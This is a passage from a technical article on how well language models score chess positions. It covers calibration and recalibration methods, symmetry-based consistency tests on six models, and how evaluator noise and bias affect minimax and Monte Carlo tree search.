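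People's average answers lie between the extremes because people disagree with one another and allow for mistakes, so a model that approaches the exact values of −1, 0 and +1 has to move away from those averages. This doesn't necessarily mean that either the people or the model are wrong. If beginners played the third game, a payoff of +0.54 might predict their results better than +1.00. The instruction to assume "reasonable" play leaves it unclear whether to give the exact value or predict actual results. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to answer for optimal play, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to answer like a novice.

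### Why a high R² is not calibration

R², the squared correlation between two sets of numbers, is unaffected by their scale. Suppose three games have optimal payoffs of −1, 0 and +1, and a model answers −0.2, 0 and +0.2. R² is a perfect 1, but the average deviation is 0.53. Converted to expected scores, the model's answers are 0.4 for a certain loss, 0.5 for a certain draw and 0.6 for a certain win. The results above include a milder case, in which o3 has a higher R² than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also a larger deviation.

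The deviation does depend on scale, but it doesn't test calibration either. A calibration test would take all the games to which a model gave a payoff near, say, +0.5 and check whether their optimal payoffs average +0.5. With 78 games, each group would be small. Averaging 20 answers also improves the models' results, because a program that queries a model once gets a noisier number.

Every item in the study is also a starting position. GPT-5's result shows that it can often tell which of two games favours the first player more. But a program playing one of these games has to compare positions in that game that are one move apart, and Collins and colleagues didn't test that.

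### Correcting the scores afterwards

If a model's scores are in the right order but too high or too low, recalibration can correct them without changing the model. This involves collecting positions with known results, fitting a rule that converts scores to chances of winning, and applying the rule to new positions. The common methods differ in how flexible the rule is.

**Logistic recalibration**, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two constants:

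corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b)))

For the worked example, a = 5.65 and b = −4.24 turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.3. Lichess's formula is the special case for centipawns in which b is 0, so level positions always get 50%. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* also fits a single constant, to convert the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. The resulting probabilities were approximately calibrated for most of the study's combinations of model and dataset, but the constant had to be refitted for each combination. Because there are so few constants to fit, a hundred or so results can give a useful first curve if the true relationship has roughly this shape.

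**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower corrected value. Suppose four equal groups with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 win 10%, 50%, 40% and 90% of their games. The middle two are out of order, so the method averages their win rates, and the corrected values are 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more data because it estimates each step from the results near it. Estimating ten steps with a standard error of about 5 percentage points each takes roughly 1,000 games.

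*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used isotonic regression with far fewer labels. Claude 3 models judged whether search results were relevant and chose phrases such as "Probably" or "Almost Certain", which the researchers converted to numbers and corrected using 30 or 100 labelled queries. Estimates of search quality from the corrected scores alone were still clearly biased, but combining the scores with the human labels gave better estimates. The researchers call the models' scores well calibrated because most relevant results scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones at most 0.4. This is evidence that the scores separate relevant results from irrelevant ones, but the same could be true if only 60% of the results scored 0.9 were relevant.

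**Quantile matching** adjusts a model's scores so that their distribution matches that of the reference values. A score higher than 80% of the model's other scores becomes the value that is higher than 80% of the reference values. The method needs samples of both scores and reference values, but they don't have to be for the same items. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 correction methods on 62,621 scores that four models gave to written answers, with human ratings from 1 to 5 as the reference. They fitted each method on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores, and quantile matching ranked first overall.

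That ranking shouldn't carry over to chances of winning. Game results are only 0, 0.5 or 1, so quantile matching would convert every score to one of those values. In the worked example, half the games are wins, so the method would change 0.9 to 1 and 0.6 to 0, raising the Brier score from 0.275 to 0.30. Quantile matching suits a reference with many values, such as an engine's evaluations, but even then it can leave a poor evaluator's scores too extreme. If a model's scores were unrelated to the positions, a calibrated correction would change them all to the average result, while quantile matching would still produce the full range of high and low scores.

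None of these corrections can fix a wrong ranking. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Suppose the worked example were reversed, so that White won 30% of the games from positions scored 0.9 and 70% from those scored 0.6. The best correction that never reverses an order would give both groups 0.5. The scores would no longer be overconfident, but they would also no longer distinguish between the two groups.

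A rule based on the score alone also can't distinguish between positions that share a score. It would give the same corrected value to both positions in the colour-swapped pair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at −450 cp, although one was bad for White and the other was good. If a model gets the sign wrong mainly when one side is to move, fitting a separate curve for each side could help, but it would need twice as many labels.

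### Whether the centipawns and the probability agree

Hu and colleagues ask for a centipawn score and a win probability in the same reply, so the two can be checked against each other. For that colour-swapped pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both positions a score of −450 cp and a win probability of 0.15. The Lichess formula converts −450 cp to 16.0%, within one percentage point of the model's figure, and converts 15% back to −471 cp.

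This kind of agreement is weak evidence that either number is right. Stockfish scored the swapped position at +425 cp, which the same formula converts to 83%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's two numbers are consistent but both wrong. DeepSeek Chat's +10,000 cp and probability of 1.0 are also consistent, but it gave them for the illegal position with a white pawn on g1.

The requested format puts the probability after the centipawn score, so a model that follows the format has already written "−450" when it produces the probability. The probability is therefore not an independent estimate. The model may simply have learned which probabilities usually accompany which scores.

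Agreement also depends on how centipawns are converted to a number between 0 and 1. By Stockfish's own scale, White's expected score at −450 cp would be close to 0, so 0.15 is too high. Which conversion applies is unclear from the prompt, where the number is White's "probability of winning" but 1.0 means a White win and 0.0 a Black win. A position that is certain to end in a draw would be 0 as a probability of winning but 0.5 on that scale.

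One reply can't show how often the two fields agree. Hu and colleagues calculated all their published measures from the centipawn scores, but they archived the raw outputs, so anyone could compare the fields for all six models. They could first count the replies in which the fields favour different sides, such as +200 cp with a probability of 0.3. They could then convert each centipawn score to a probability and average the gap between the converted and stated values.

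### What researchers have not measured

A search found no study that compares a language model's prompted scores for chess positions with the results of games from those positions. Some tests of position scores, such as *ChessQA* with its five centipawn values, don't require the model to give a probability.

The closest direct test of stated probabilities in a chess-like game had models estimate the location of a hidden piece rather than the chance of winning. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) had language models play a variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of at least 0.5. A calibrated model would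 have been right about roughly half or more of these, but Flash-Lite was right about only one. In the first of two batches, its Brier score at captures was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 from spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces.

This probably overstates the problem for ordinary position scores. An opponent is less likely to leave the royal piece where it can be taken, so captures are an unfavourable sample. Joshi also cites a benchmark of 15 models in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated by a wide margin. Four other configurations, tested on 8 to 24 such captures each, showed the same pattern more weakly.

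The missing study would not be hard to run. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* calculated the average game result at each Stockfish evaluation. It analysed about 4,500 games, keeping only those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the two were less than 50 points apart. The same could be done with a language model's scores. A smaller study could use the 500 positions in Hu and colleagues' archive that come from rated Lichess games. But splitting them into ten groups of 50 would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the positions come from early in the game, when most are too level to test high or low scores.

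A proper test would use a prompt that states who is playing and how a draw counts. It would take one position per game and set aside some games to check any correction to the scores. It would also report how many positions the model left unscored, and compare the model's Brier score with those of two simple alternatives: predicting the average result for every position, and converting Stockfish's evaluation to an expected result with a curve fitted to the same kind of players.

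## Whether equivalent positions get equivalent scores

Consistency is easier to test than accuracy, which requires an engine or a solved position, or calibration, which requires game results. If two positions must have the same value and a model scores one at +400 cp and the other at −100 cp, at least one score is wrong, whatever the true value is.

### Three kinds of consistency

In the table, f(s) is the model's score for position s, always from White's point of view.

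| Consistency across | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Repeated calls | f₁(s) = f₂(s) for any two calls with the same prompt |
| Equivalent positions | f(g(s)) = χ(g) × f(s) |
| A position and the positions that follow it | f(s) = the highest f(s′) if White is to move, the lowest if Black is |

In the second row, g is a change to the board that shouldn't affect who is winning, such as a mirror image. The factor χ(g) is −1 if the change swaps the two colours and +1 otherwise. In the third row, s′ is any position reachable in one legal move. The third row is the rule Shannon's program uses to pass scores back, and it gives a position the same score as its best move.

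For repeated calls, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures exact consistency, the share of items that receive the same whole-number score in all three runs. For equivalent positions, Hu and colleagues define a consistency error, the average of (f(s) − χ(g) × f(g(s)))² over the positions s and all the changes g that apply to them. Their published results use the gap without squaring it.

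A gap also sets a minimum for the error. Suppose two mirror-image positions have the unknown value v, and the model scores them a and b. Then

|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|

so the average error is at least half the gap. With scores of +400 and −100 it is at least 250 cp. The test can't show which score is wrong, and it says nothing about errors that both scores share.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same reasoning outside games. In one example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Anyone can check this before the tournament starts.

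A single move can show that a position's score is inconsistent with those of its successors. If White is to move in a position scored +50 and one legal move leads to a position scored +400, the two scores contradict each other, because White could play that move. Detecting the opposite contradiction, in which a position scores higher than all of its successors, requires scoring the result of every legal move. Positions with only one legal move are the easiest to check, since the value before the move must equal the value after it.

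Hu and colleagues' forced-move set would suit this test with one more query per position, but they asked for a score only before the move. Their pairs of positions one move apart don't test the relation either, because the move need not be the best one. They also compare only the size of the change in the model's score with the size of the change in Stockfish's, so a model whose score rises by 300 cp when Stockfish's falls by 300 cp has a gap of zero. A search found no study that checks a language model's scores before and after the best move.

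### How to mirror, swap and rotate a position

Chess has several symmetries that change the text of a position but not its value. Here they are for the rook-and-bishop ending used earlier:

| Change | FEN | Value for White |
|---|---|---|
| None | `4k3/R7/8/4K3/4B3/8/4r3/8 w - - 0 1` | v |
| Left–right mirror | `3k4/7R/8/3K4/3B4/8/3r4/8 w - - 0 1` | v |
| Colour swap | `8/4R3/8/4b3/4k3/8/r7/4K3 b - - 0 1` | −v |
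| 180° rotation | `8/3r4/8/3B4/3K4/8/7R/3k4 w - - 0 1` | v |

The left–right mirror reverses the squares within each rank, so the a-file becomes the h-file. Any en passant square moves too. Pawns still move in the same direction, so they cause no trouble. But a king on e1 lands on d1, where the rules don't let it castle, so the mirrored position is equivalent only if neither side has castling rights.

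The colour swap reverses the order of the ranks, exchanges capital and small letters, and gives the move to the other side. Castling rights pass to the opposite colour, and an en passant square moves from the sixth rank to the third or from the third to the sixth. The swap works for every chess position. Each side takes over the other's situation, so White's score changes sign.

Reading the piece-placement part of the FEN backwards rotates the position by 180°, while the colours and the side to move stay the same. The rotated position is equivalent to the original only if there are no pawns or castling rights. For example, a white pawn on e2 would land on d7, one step from promotion.

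### What the tests found in chess engines

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. It suits programs whose correct output nobody knows, such as chess engines, which play better than any person who could check their scores. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues applied it to Stockfish 15 in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023). Besides symmetries, they checked that a position keeps roughly the same score after the engine's best move, and that replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, doesn't lower its owner's score. They found violations of every relation they tested.

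A pair counted as a violation only if its scores, x and y, differed too much by both the absolute gap, |x − y|, and the relative gap, |x − y| / (|x| + |y|). Under this rule, a difference between +1,000 and +1,100, which hardly matters, is not a violation, but one between +50 and +150 is. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reran the original test at depth 10 in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They found that 30.9% of colour-swapped pairs violated the strictest limits and 10.5% violated the loosest, which allow a gap of 100 cp.

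Deeper search alone did not remove the problem in the replication, although the replication is often summarised as showing that it did. On the original positions, many of them random boards or checkmate puzzles, colour-swap violations rose by about 7 percentage points on average at depths of 15 and 20. They fell sharply when Martin and colleagues combined depth 20 with positions from real games. For 21,000 positions from Lichess, the share that failed the left–right mirror test averaged 3.4% across all the limits and was close to zero for gaps above 30 cp.

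Martin and colleagues traced much of the inconsistency to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Mirroring the board changes that order. Since the engine skips lines that look unpromising compared with what it has already found, a different order can lead it to search different lines. Forcing the engine to use matching orders at depth 10 removed 95% of the colour-swap differences on random positions. At depth 20 the same fix removed only 10%, and most of the remaining differences were tiny or involved positions that were already decided. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish gave +66 cp at depth 20 and −217 cp for the colour-swapped copy, though the two scores matched at depths 19 and 21.

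Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. They compared its score for a position with its score after its own recommended move, while varying how many positions it searched:

| Positions searched | Scores that differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
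| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first row shows the neural network's scores without search, the engine's closest equivalent to a prompted evaluator. Without search, even a strong network is inconsistent fairly often, and a small search removes most of the large inconsistencies. Results for Stockfish also suggest that search improves consistency. Fluri and colleagues found that its older handwritten evaluation function was more consistent than its neural network when the two were matched for playing strength, but this meant letting the older version search far more positions. With equal searches, the older version was about as inconsistent as the neural network or worse.

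Rare failures can still be severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black no chance of winning.

### Six language models on transformed positions

Hu and colleagues applied the symmetries to language models, and also compared each model's score for a FEN with its score for the same position in words. They call a pair consistent if both scores are at most 10,000 cp in magnitude and lie within 300 cp of what the symmetry requires. The percentages cover all 500 pairs in each test, including those a model left unanswered:

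| Model | Colour swap | Mirror | Rotation | FEN and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% |

The limit of 300 cp, about the value of a bishop or knight, is generous near equality. A model that repeated its first score after a colour swap would pass whenever that score was within 150 cp of zero. Scores for the early real-game positions in the last column are mostly small, which makes agreement there easier. The limit is strict in lopsided positions, where scores of +1,200 and +1,600 count as inconsistent although the Lichess formula puts them less than one percentage point apart. But many gaps are too large for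 the choice of limit to matter much. A fifth of the gaps above 200 cp exceeded 1,000 cp.

Engines do far better, although the comparison is rough because Leela's test positions came from master games and the language models' came from random play. By the Lichess formula, a 300 cp gap from a level position is about 0.5 on Leela's scale. With a search of 400 positions, Leela's scores for colour-swapped boards differed by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

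With rotation left out, ranking the models by average gap gives nearly the same order as ranking them by error against Stockfish. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best two on both measures, swap places. Consistency might therefore be a useful way to compare models in games that have no strong engine. However, the evidence comes from six models, and one of the four tests in the average, which uses pairs of positions one move apart, itself relies on Stockfish.

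### One colour-swapped pair

The pair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at −450 cp twice shows how a symmetry test can expose an error that an accuracy test would miss. Black is to move and clearly ahead in the original, so after the swap White is to move and clearly ahead. The two scores should add up to zero, and the size of their sum is the gap:

| Evaluator | Original | Swapped | Gap | Average error against Stockfish |
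|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | −447 | +425 | 22 cp | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −450 | −450 | 900 cp | 439 cp |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | −280 | −280 | 560 cp | 436 cp |
| DeepSeek Chat | −150 | +150 | 0 cp | 286 cp |

On the original position alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is off by 3 cp and looks the most accurate by far. But we can tell from the 900 cp gap, without using Stockfish, that its average error over the pair must be about 450 cp. The average error measured against Stockfish is slightly lower only because Stockfish's own two scores are not exact opposites. DeepSeek Chat's scores are perfectly consistent under the swap, but both underestimate the advantage by nearly 300 cp.

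Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned −450 for both positions, favouring Black each time. The common confusion of scoring from the point of view of the side to move doesn't explain this, because the side to move is ahead in both positions and both scores would have been +450. The model may have favoured the correct side in the original position for the wrong reasons, or misread the swapped board.

### How averages hid the rotation failures

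No model gave consistent scores to more than about one rotated pair in ten. They failed in different ways, however, and this makes the average gaps very misleading:

| Model | Consistent pairs | Inconsistent | Mate-level | Unanswered | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 | 2,531 cp |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 | 1,047 cp |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 | 997 cp |
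| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 | 855 cp |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 | 726 cp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 | 627 cp |

The average gap leaves out mate-level pairs, which have at least one mate-level score, and unanswered pairs, which have at least one null answer or failed call. GPT-5.1's average covers 366 pairs, including 352 of the 486 that were not consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's covers 48 pairs, because in most of the others it either claimed a forced mate or declined to answer. Kimi K2 Turbo was consistent on 52% of pairs with two ordinary scores and 9% of all pairs.

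In the original version of their study, Hu and colleagues described GPT-5.1's performance under rotation as catastrophic and praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo as robust. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* repeats the claim that GPT-5.1's score changes by about 25 pawns and attributes the change to the model's large amount of training data. Hu and colleagues withdrew the comparison between models in their revised version, because GPT-5.1's average includes most of its failures while the other models' averages leave out most of theirs. They recommend reporting what happened to every query alongside any average.

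The same effect is weaker in the mirror test. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average gap, 95 cp, but left 109 pairs unanswered. Its consistent share is 71.0% if those pairs count as failures, which puts it behind DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5.1, and 90.8% if they are excluded, which puts it ahead of both. The provider's traffic limits caused many of the missing answers, so the fair figure is probably somewhere between the two.

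### Why rotation is so much harder

Hu and colleagues suggest that the rotated strings look unfamiliar. A FEN normally begins with Black's home ranks and ends with White's, but after rotation the white king is on one of Black's two home ranks in 444 of the 500 boards. The colour-swap results fit this explanation. A colour swap alters the text at least as much as a rotation does, because it changes the case of every piece letter and reverses the order of the ranks. But the result looks like an ordinary position, with Black's pieces mostly at the top, and the models did far better on it. How unusual the new string looks seems to matter more than how much of the old one has changed.

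Unfamiliar text could make the models misread the board or misjudge a board they have read correctly. In most of the null answers described earlier, the models reported kings that weren't on the board, which suggests misreading. These explanations are weak evidence, though, because a model writes the null first. It may return null because the board is unfamiliar and then give a plausible fault as the reason. Still, the models returned null almost four times as often for rotated boards as for the same boards before rotation, and that increase doesn't depend on their explanations.

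The test positions are also unusual, because the researchers took boards from random play and removed the pawns, which produces arrangements that hardly ever occur in games. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated one lacked, so those pairs weren't strictly equivalent. But Stockfish's two scores for each pair were within 80 cp of each other, a difference far too small to explain gaps of thousands. Repeating the test with pawnless positions from real games would show how much the unusual boards contribute to the gaps.

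Studies of models' moves also suggest that unfamiliarity matters. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss and others, 2026) found that the average centipawn loss of models' moves grew steadily as positions became less like known ones. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* found that, without reasoning, GPT-5 chose a legal move on a randomly filled board only about a quarter of the time. With moderate reasoning, nearly all its moves were legal, but they were still poor. If scoring works the same way, reasoning would remove many of the imaginary kings without making the scores accurate.

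Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in Hu and colleagues' study that reasoned before answering, did no better than the others on rotated boards, but it differs from them in too many other ways to show whether reasoning helps. A search found no 2026 test in which a reasoning model scored transformed chess positions. The results above describe models from 2025 that mostly answered without reasoning, and newer models may do much better.

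### How much varies from one call to the next

Hu and colleagues queried each input once, so part of every gap could be variation that would also appear if they queried the same position twice. A temperature of 0 reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests that a hosted model's answers may still vary because providers process many users' requests together, or because some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

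The available measurements come from models that judge text:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped between trials from 13.3% to 2.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question half its verdicts still flipped.
- *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times each on answers from chatbots. The most repeatable, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.
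- *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at their lowest reasoning effort and a temperature of 1. Agreement between repeated calls, measured by a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. Agreement between a single call and human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75.

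The last result is a warning against using repeatability as a sign of quality. A model can make the same mistake every time.

Comparing a model's scores for the same chess positions in FEN and in words gives a rough idea of how much its scores vary between calls, since any such variation adds to the gap between the two descriptions. GPT-5.1's scores for the two descriptions differed by only 48 cp on average, so variation between calls is unlikely to explain its average gap of more than 2,500 cp on rotated boards, although its scores might vary more in those unusual positions. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores for the two descriptions differed by 476 cp on average, so variation between calls could account for much of its inconsistency elsewhere.

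Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters and measured the effect of rewording a question separately from random variation. They compared the models' forecasts for reworded versions of a question with the forecasts the models gave when asked exactly the same question four times. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large contradictions. The same control for chess would take a few extra model calls per position.

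### A perfectly consistent judge can be wrong

Shannon's formula gives White +390 cp in the rook-and-bishop ending. Mirroring or rotating the board doesn't change the pieces or the number of legal moves, so the score stays at +390 cp. Swapping the colours changes it to −390 cp. The formula also gives the same score each time it is run on the same position, so it passes every symmetry and repeat test. However, all four scores are wrong because the position is a draw.

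Comparing a position's score with the scores of its successors can catch some of these errors. In the middle of a queen exchange, Shannon's formula puts one side a queen ahead, then level again after the recapture, so at least one of those scores was misleading. But an evaluator that scores every position 0 also passes this test and all the others.

Such a judge fails only where the game has ended. Under the rules, a checkmated side has lost, so a score of 0 is wrong there. If a judge scored every finished game correctly and satisfied the successor relation in every position, all its scores would be right. Programmers use the same reasoning to build tablebases backwards from finished positions. Nobody can check every position in chess, so the test can only find errors, and passing it on a sample proves little.

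### Averaging over symmetric copies

An inconsistent model suggests an obvious remedy, which is to score several equivalent versions of a position, correct the signs and take the average:

average score = (1/k) × sum of χ(g) × f(g(s)) over k versions, including the original

A position with castling rights has two versions, the original and the colour swap. Without castling rights there are four, because each of those two can also be mirrored. A position without pawns or castling rights has sixteen. If the program always averages over every version, equivalent positions get the same average, apart from variation between calls, because they share the same versions. Testing the averaged scores for symmetry would then be pointless, since even a model that evaluates positions badly would pass.

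Averaging scores across equivalent versions of a position improves accuracy only if the errors differ between versions. If four scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 200 cp, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 100 cp. Averaging does not reduce an error that every version shares, as with Shannon's +390 cp. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same limit when models graded essays repeatedly, and concluded that repetition makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

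For the colour-swapped pair above, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average is (−450 + 450) / 2 = 0. Averaging reduces the error on the position whose score had the wrong sign but increases it on the one whose score was nearly perfect, so the average error over the two positions barely changes, from 439 to 436 cp. DeepSeek Chat's average for the original position is still −150 cp, which underestimates the advantage.

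Averaging can also make the score less accurate if the model misjudges some versions of the position. Suppose the four sign-corrected scores for a position are +120, +150, +90 and −2,400. Their mean is −510, which gives the advantage to the wrong side, while their median is +105. A median is therefore better for models that occasionally return extreme scores. Rotated boards are best left out because all six models handled them poorly.

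Another option is to ask the model to make its answers consistent. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite before answering. The share of questions with large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Asking for scores of a chess position and its colour swap together might likewise correct the signs of the two scores without making the model's judgement more coherent in other ways.

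A search found no test of symmetry averaging with language models' position scores. Hu and colleagues' archived outputs contain both scores for every pair, so anyone could compare the averages with Stockfish without querying the models again. The difference between the two scores may be more useful than their average. If they differ by 900 cp, at least one has a large error, so a program can set that position aside or send it to an engine. Both scores can still be wrong when the difference is small.

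## What a search needs from its evaluator

A search program compares many scores before it plays one move. Some errors in those scores don't affect the move, while others grow with every comparison. How the program combines the scores determines which errors matter.

### Where the score enters minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

Shannon's procedure of looking a fixed number of half-moves ahead and passing the best scores back is now called minimax. The evaluator only scores the positions where the program stops looking ahead.

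Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) doesn't look equally far in every direction. It adds one position to its tree at a time and spends more effort on moves that have done well so far. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the most widely used version, UCT, which repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, always picking the move with the highest value of Q + c × √(ln N / n). Q is the move's average score so far for the player choosing it, n is how often the program has tried the move, N is how often it has reached the position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has seldom tried.
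2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it obtains a score for it and adds the position.
3. It includes the new score in the running average of every position along the path.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

Early versions of MCTS got the score in step 2 by finishing the game with random moves and recording the result. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, this made MCTS successful in Go, for which researchers had found no efficient way to estimate a position's value. Minimax with a good evaluation function still does better in chess, checkers and Othello, where a single capture can change the score greatly. A prompted evaluator can supply the score in either method.

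### Which distortions change the move

Minimax only compares scores, so it chooses the same move if a distortion f always keeps them in the same order. For any two scores a and b, the higher of f(a) and f(b) is f applied to the higher of a and b, and the same holds for the lower. The scores can therefore be in centipawns or Lichess percentages, and a model can exaggerate every advantage fivefold, without changing the move. The distortion must not create ties, though, as coarse scoring ranges do.

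MCTS is more sensitive because it averages. In this invented example, White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and the program has scored each resulting position once, from 0 to 1 for White. The distorted scores come from a model that gives 0.7 when it should give 0.9:

| Scores | After A | After B | Minimax values | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.2 | A 0.50, B 0.20 | A 0.50, B 0.55 |
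| Distorted | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.2 | A 0.50, B 0.20 | A 0.50, B 0.45 |

Minimax chooses A both times. B has the higher average with accurate scores and A with distorted ones, although the four positions stay in the same order. The distortion happens to help here, since Black would answer B with the reply worth 0.2. With more visits, MCTS would try that reply more often and B's average would fall towards 0.2 anyway.

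Changing the units of the scores can alter an MCTS program's play. The bonus in step 1 doesn't scale with the scores, so halving every score has the same effect on the choice as doubling c, and the program spreads its visits more evenly. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change how tried moves compare with one another, but it can change how they compare with untried moves if the program starts those at a fixed value such as 0.

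Extreme scores cause trouble in both minimax and MCTS. Among the six models that Hu and colleagues tested on positions from random play, GPT-5.1 made the fewest false claims of forced mate, 10 in 2,822 scores. If such errors occurred at random, a set of 30 scores would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a set of 900 about 96% of the time. Minimax can often discard a false mate because the opponent's best reply leads elsewhere, but MCTS includes it in an average. One score of 30,000 among 50 scores near zero raises the average by 600 cp, more than the value of a rook. Converting each score to an expected score before averaging limits the damage, because one false mate among 50 otherwise level positions then raises the average by only 0.01.

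A model's scores may also be biased towards whichever side is to move. Minimax to a fixed depth nearly always stops with the same player to move, so a constant bias of this kind cancels out. MCTS stops at different depths, so it mixes scores that lean towards White with scores that lean towards Black. Reporting every score from the wrong player's point of view is worse, because a program that scores the position after each legal move would then play its worst move.

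### How noise picks the wrong move

A single score can be written as

score = true value + bias + noise

where the bias stays the same each time the model scores that position and the noise changes from call to call. Suppose that two moves have true values of 0.55 and 0.50, and that each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no bias. Near equality, the Lichess formula makes this a difference of about half a pawn and noise of about 110 cp. GPT-5.1's average error in early real games was 112 cp, though some of that was probably bias.

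Suppose two moves have true values that differ by 0.05, and the evaluator's score for each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two scores then has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141. If the noise is normally distributed, the better move scores higher with probability Φ(0.05 / 0.141) = 64%, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. Averaging k independent calls for each move divides the noise by √k. With 16 calls, the noise in each move's average score falls to 0.025, and the better move scores higher 92% of the time.

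The last column of the table adds a bias. The model underrates the better move by 0.08, perhaps because it dislikes sacrifices.

| Calls per move | Noise in the average | Better move first, no bias | Better move first, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 64% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 76% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.025 | 92% | 20% |
| 64 | 0.0125 | 99.8% | 4% |

The biased scores average 0.47 for the better move and 0.50 for the other. Each extra call brings the averages closer to these values, so the program becomes more likely to choose the worse move. A bias that is the same for both moves does no harm, because it cancels in the comparison.

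Choosing among many moves is much harder than choosing between two. If one move is 0.05 better than 29 equally good alternatives, one unbiased score per move ranks the best move first only 8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. Sixteen calls per move raise this to 49% but require 480 calls in total.

The highest of many noisy scores is also too high on average. The largest of 30 independent normal errors averages about 2.04 standard deviations, so if 30 moves have equal value and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.2 above the true value on average. Suppose White can force a draw worth 0.50 or play one of 30 moves worth 0.45. The highest of the 30 scores will average about 0.65, so the program will usually reject the draw. With only five moves, the overstatement is about 0.12, so noise also biases minimax towards positions where the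 player to move has more options.

A search that uses its highest estimate in place of the highest true value gets a biased result. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) calls this kind of substitution "a cardinal sin of statistics", but acknowledges that programs that make it usually play better the deeper they search. MCTS reduces the problem by averaging over many positions, but its averages also include replies that a good opponent would never play.

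### When searching deeper makes play worse

Minimax compares evaluations at every level of the search, so deeper searches can magnify the evaluator's errors. When this makes a deeper search choose worse moves than a shallow one, researchers call it search pathology.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a game where every position is won or lost and every player has two moves. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 10% of positions, independently of one another. White is to move in a lost position, so both White's moves lead to positions that Black can win. The program looks two half-moves ahead:

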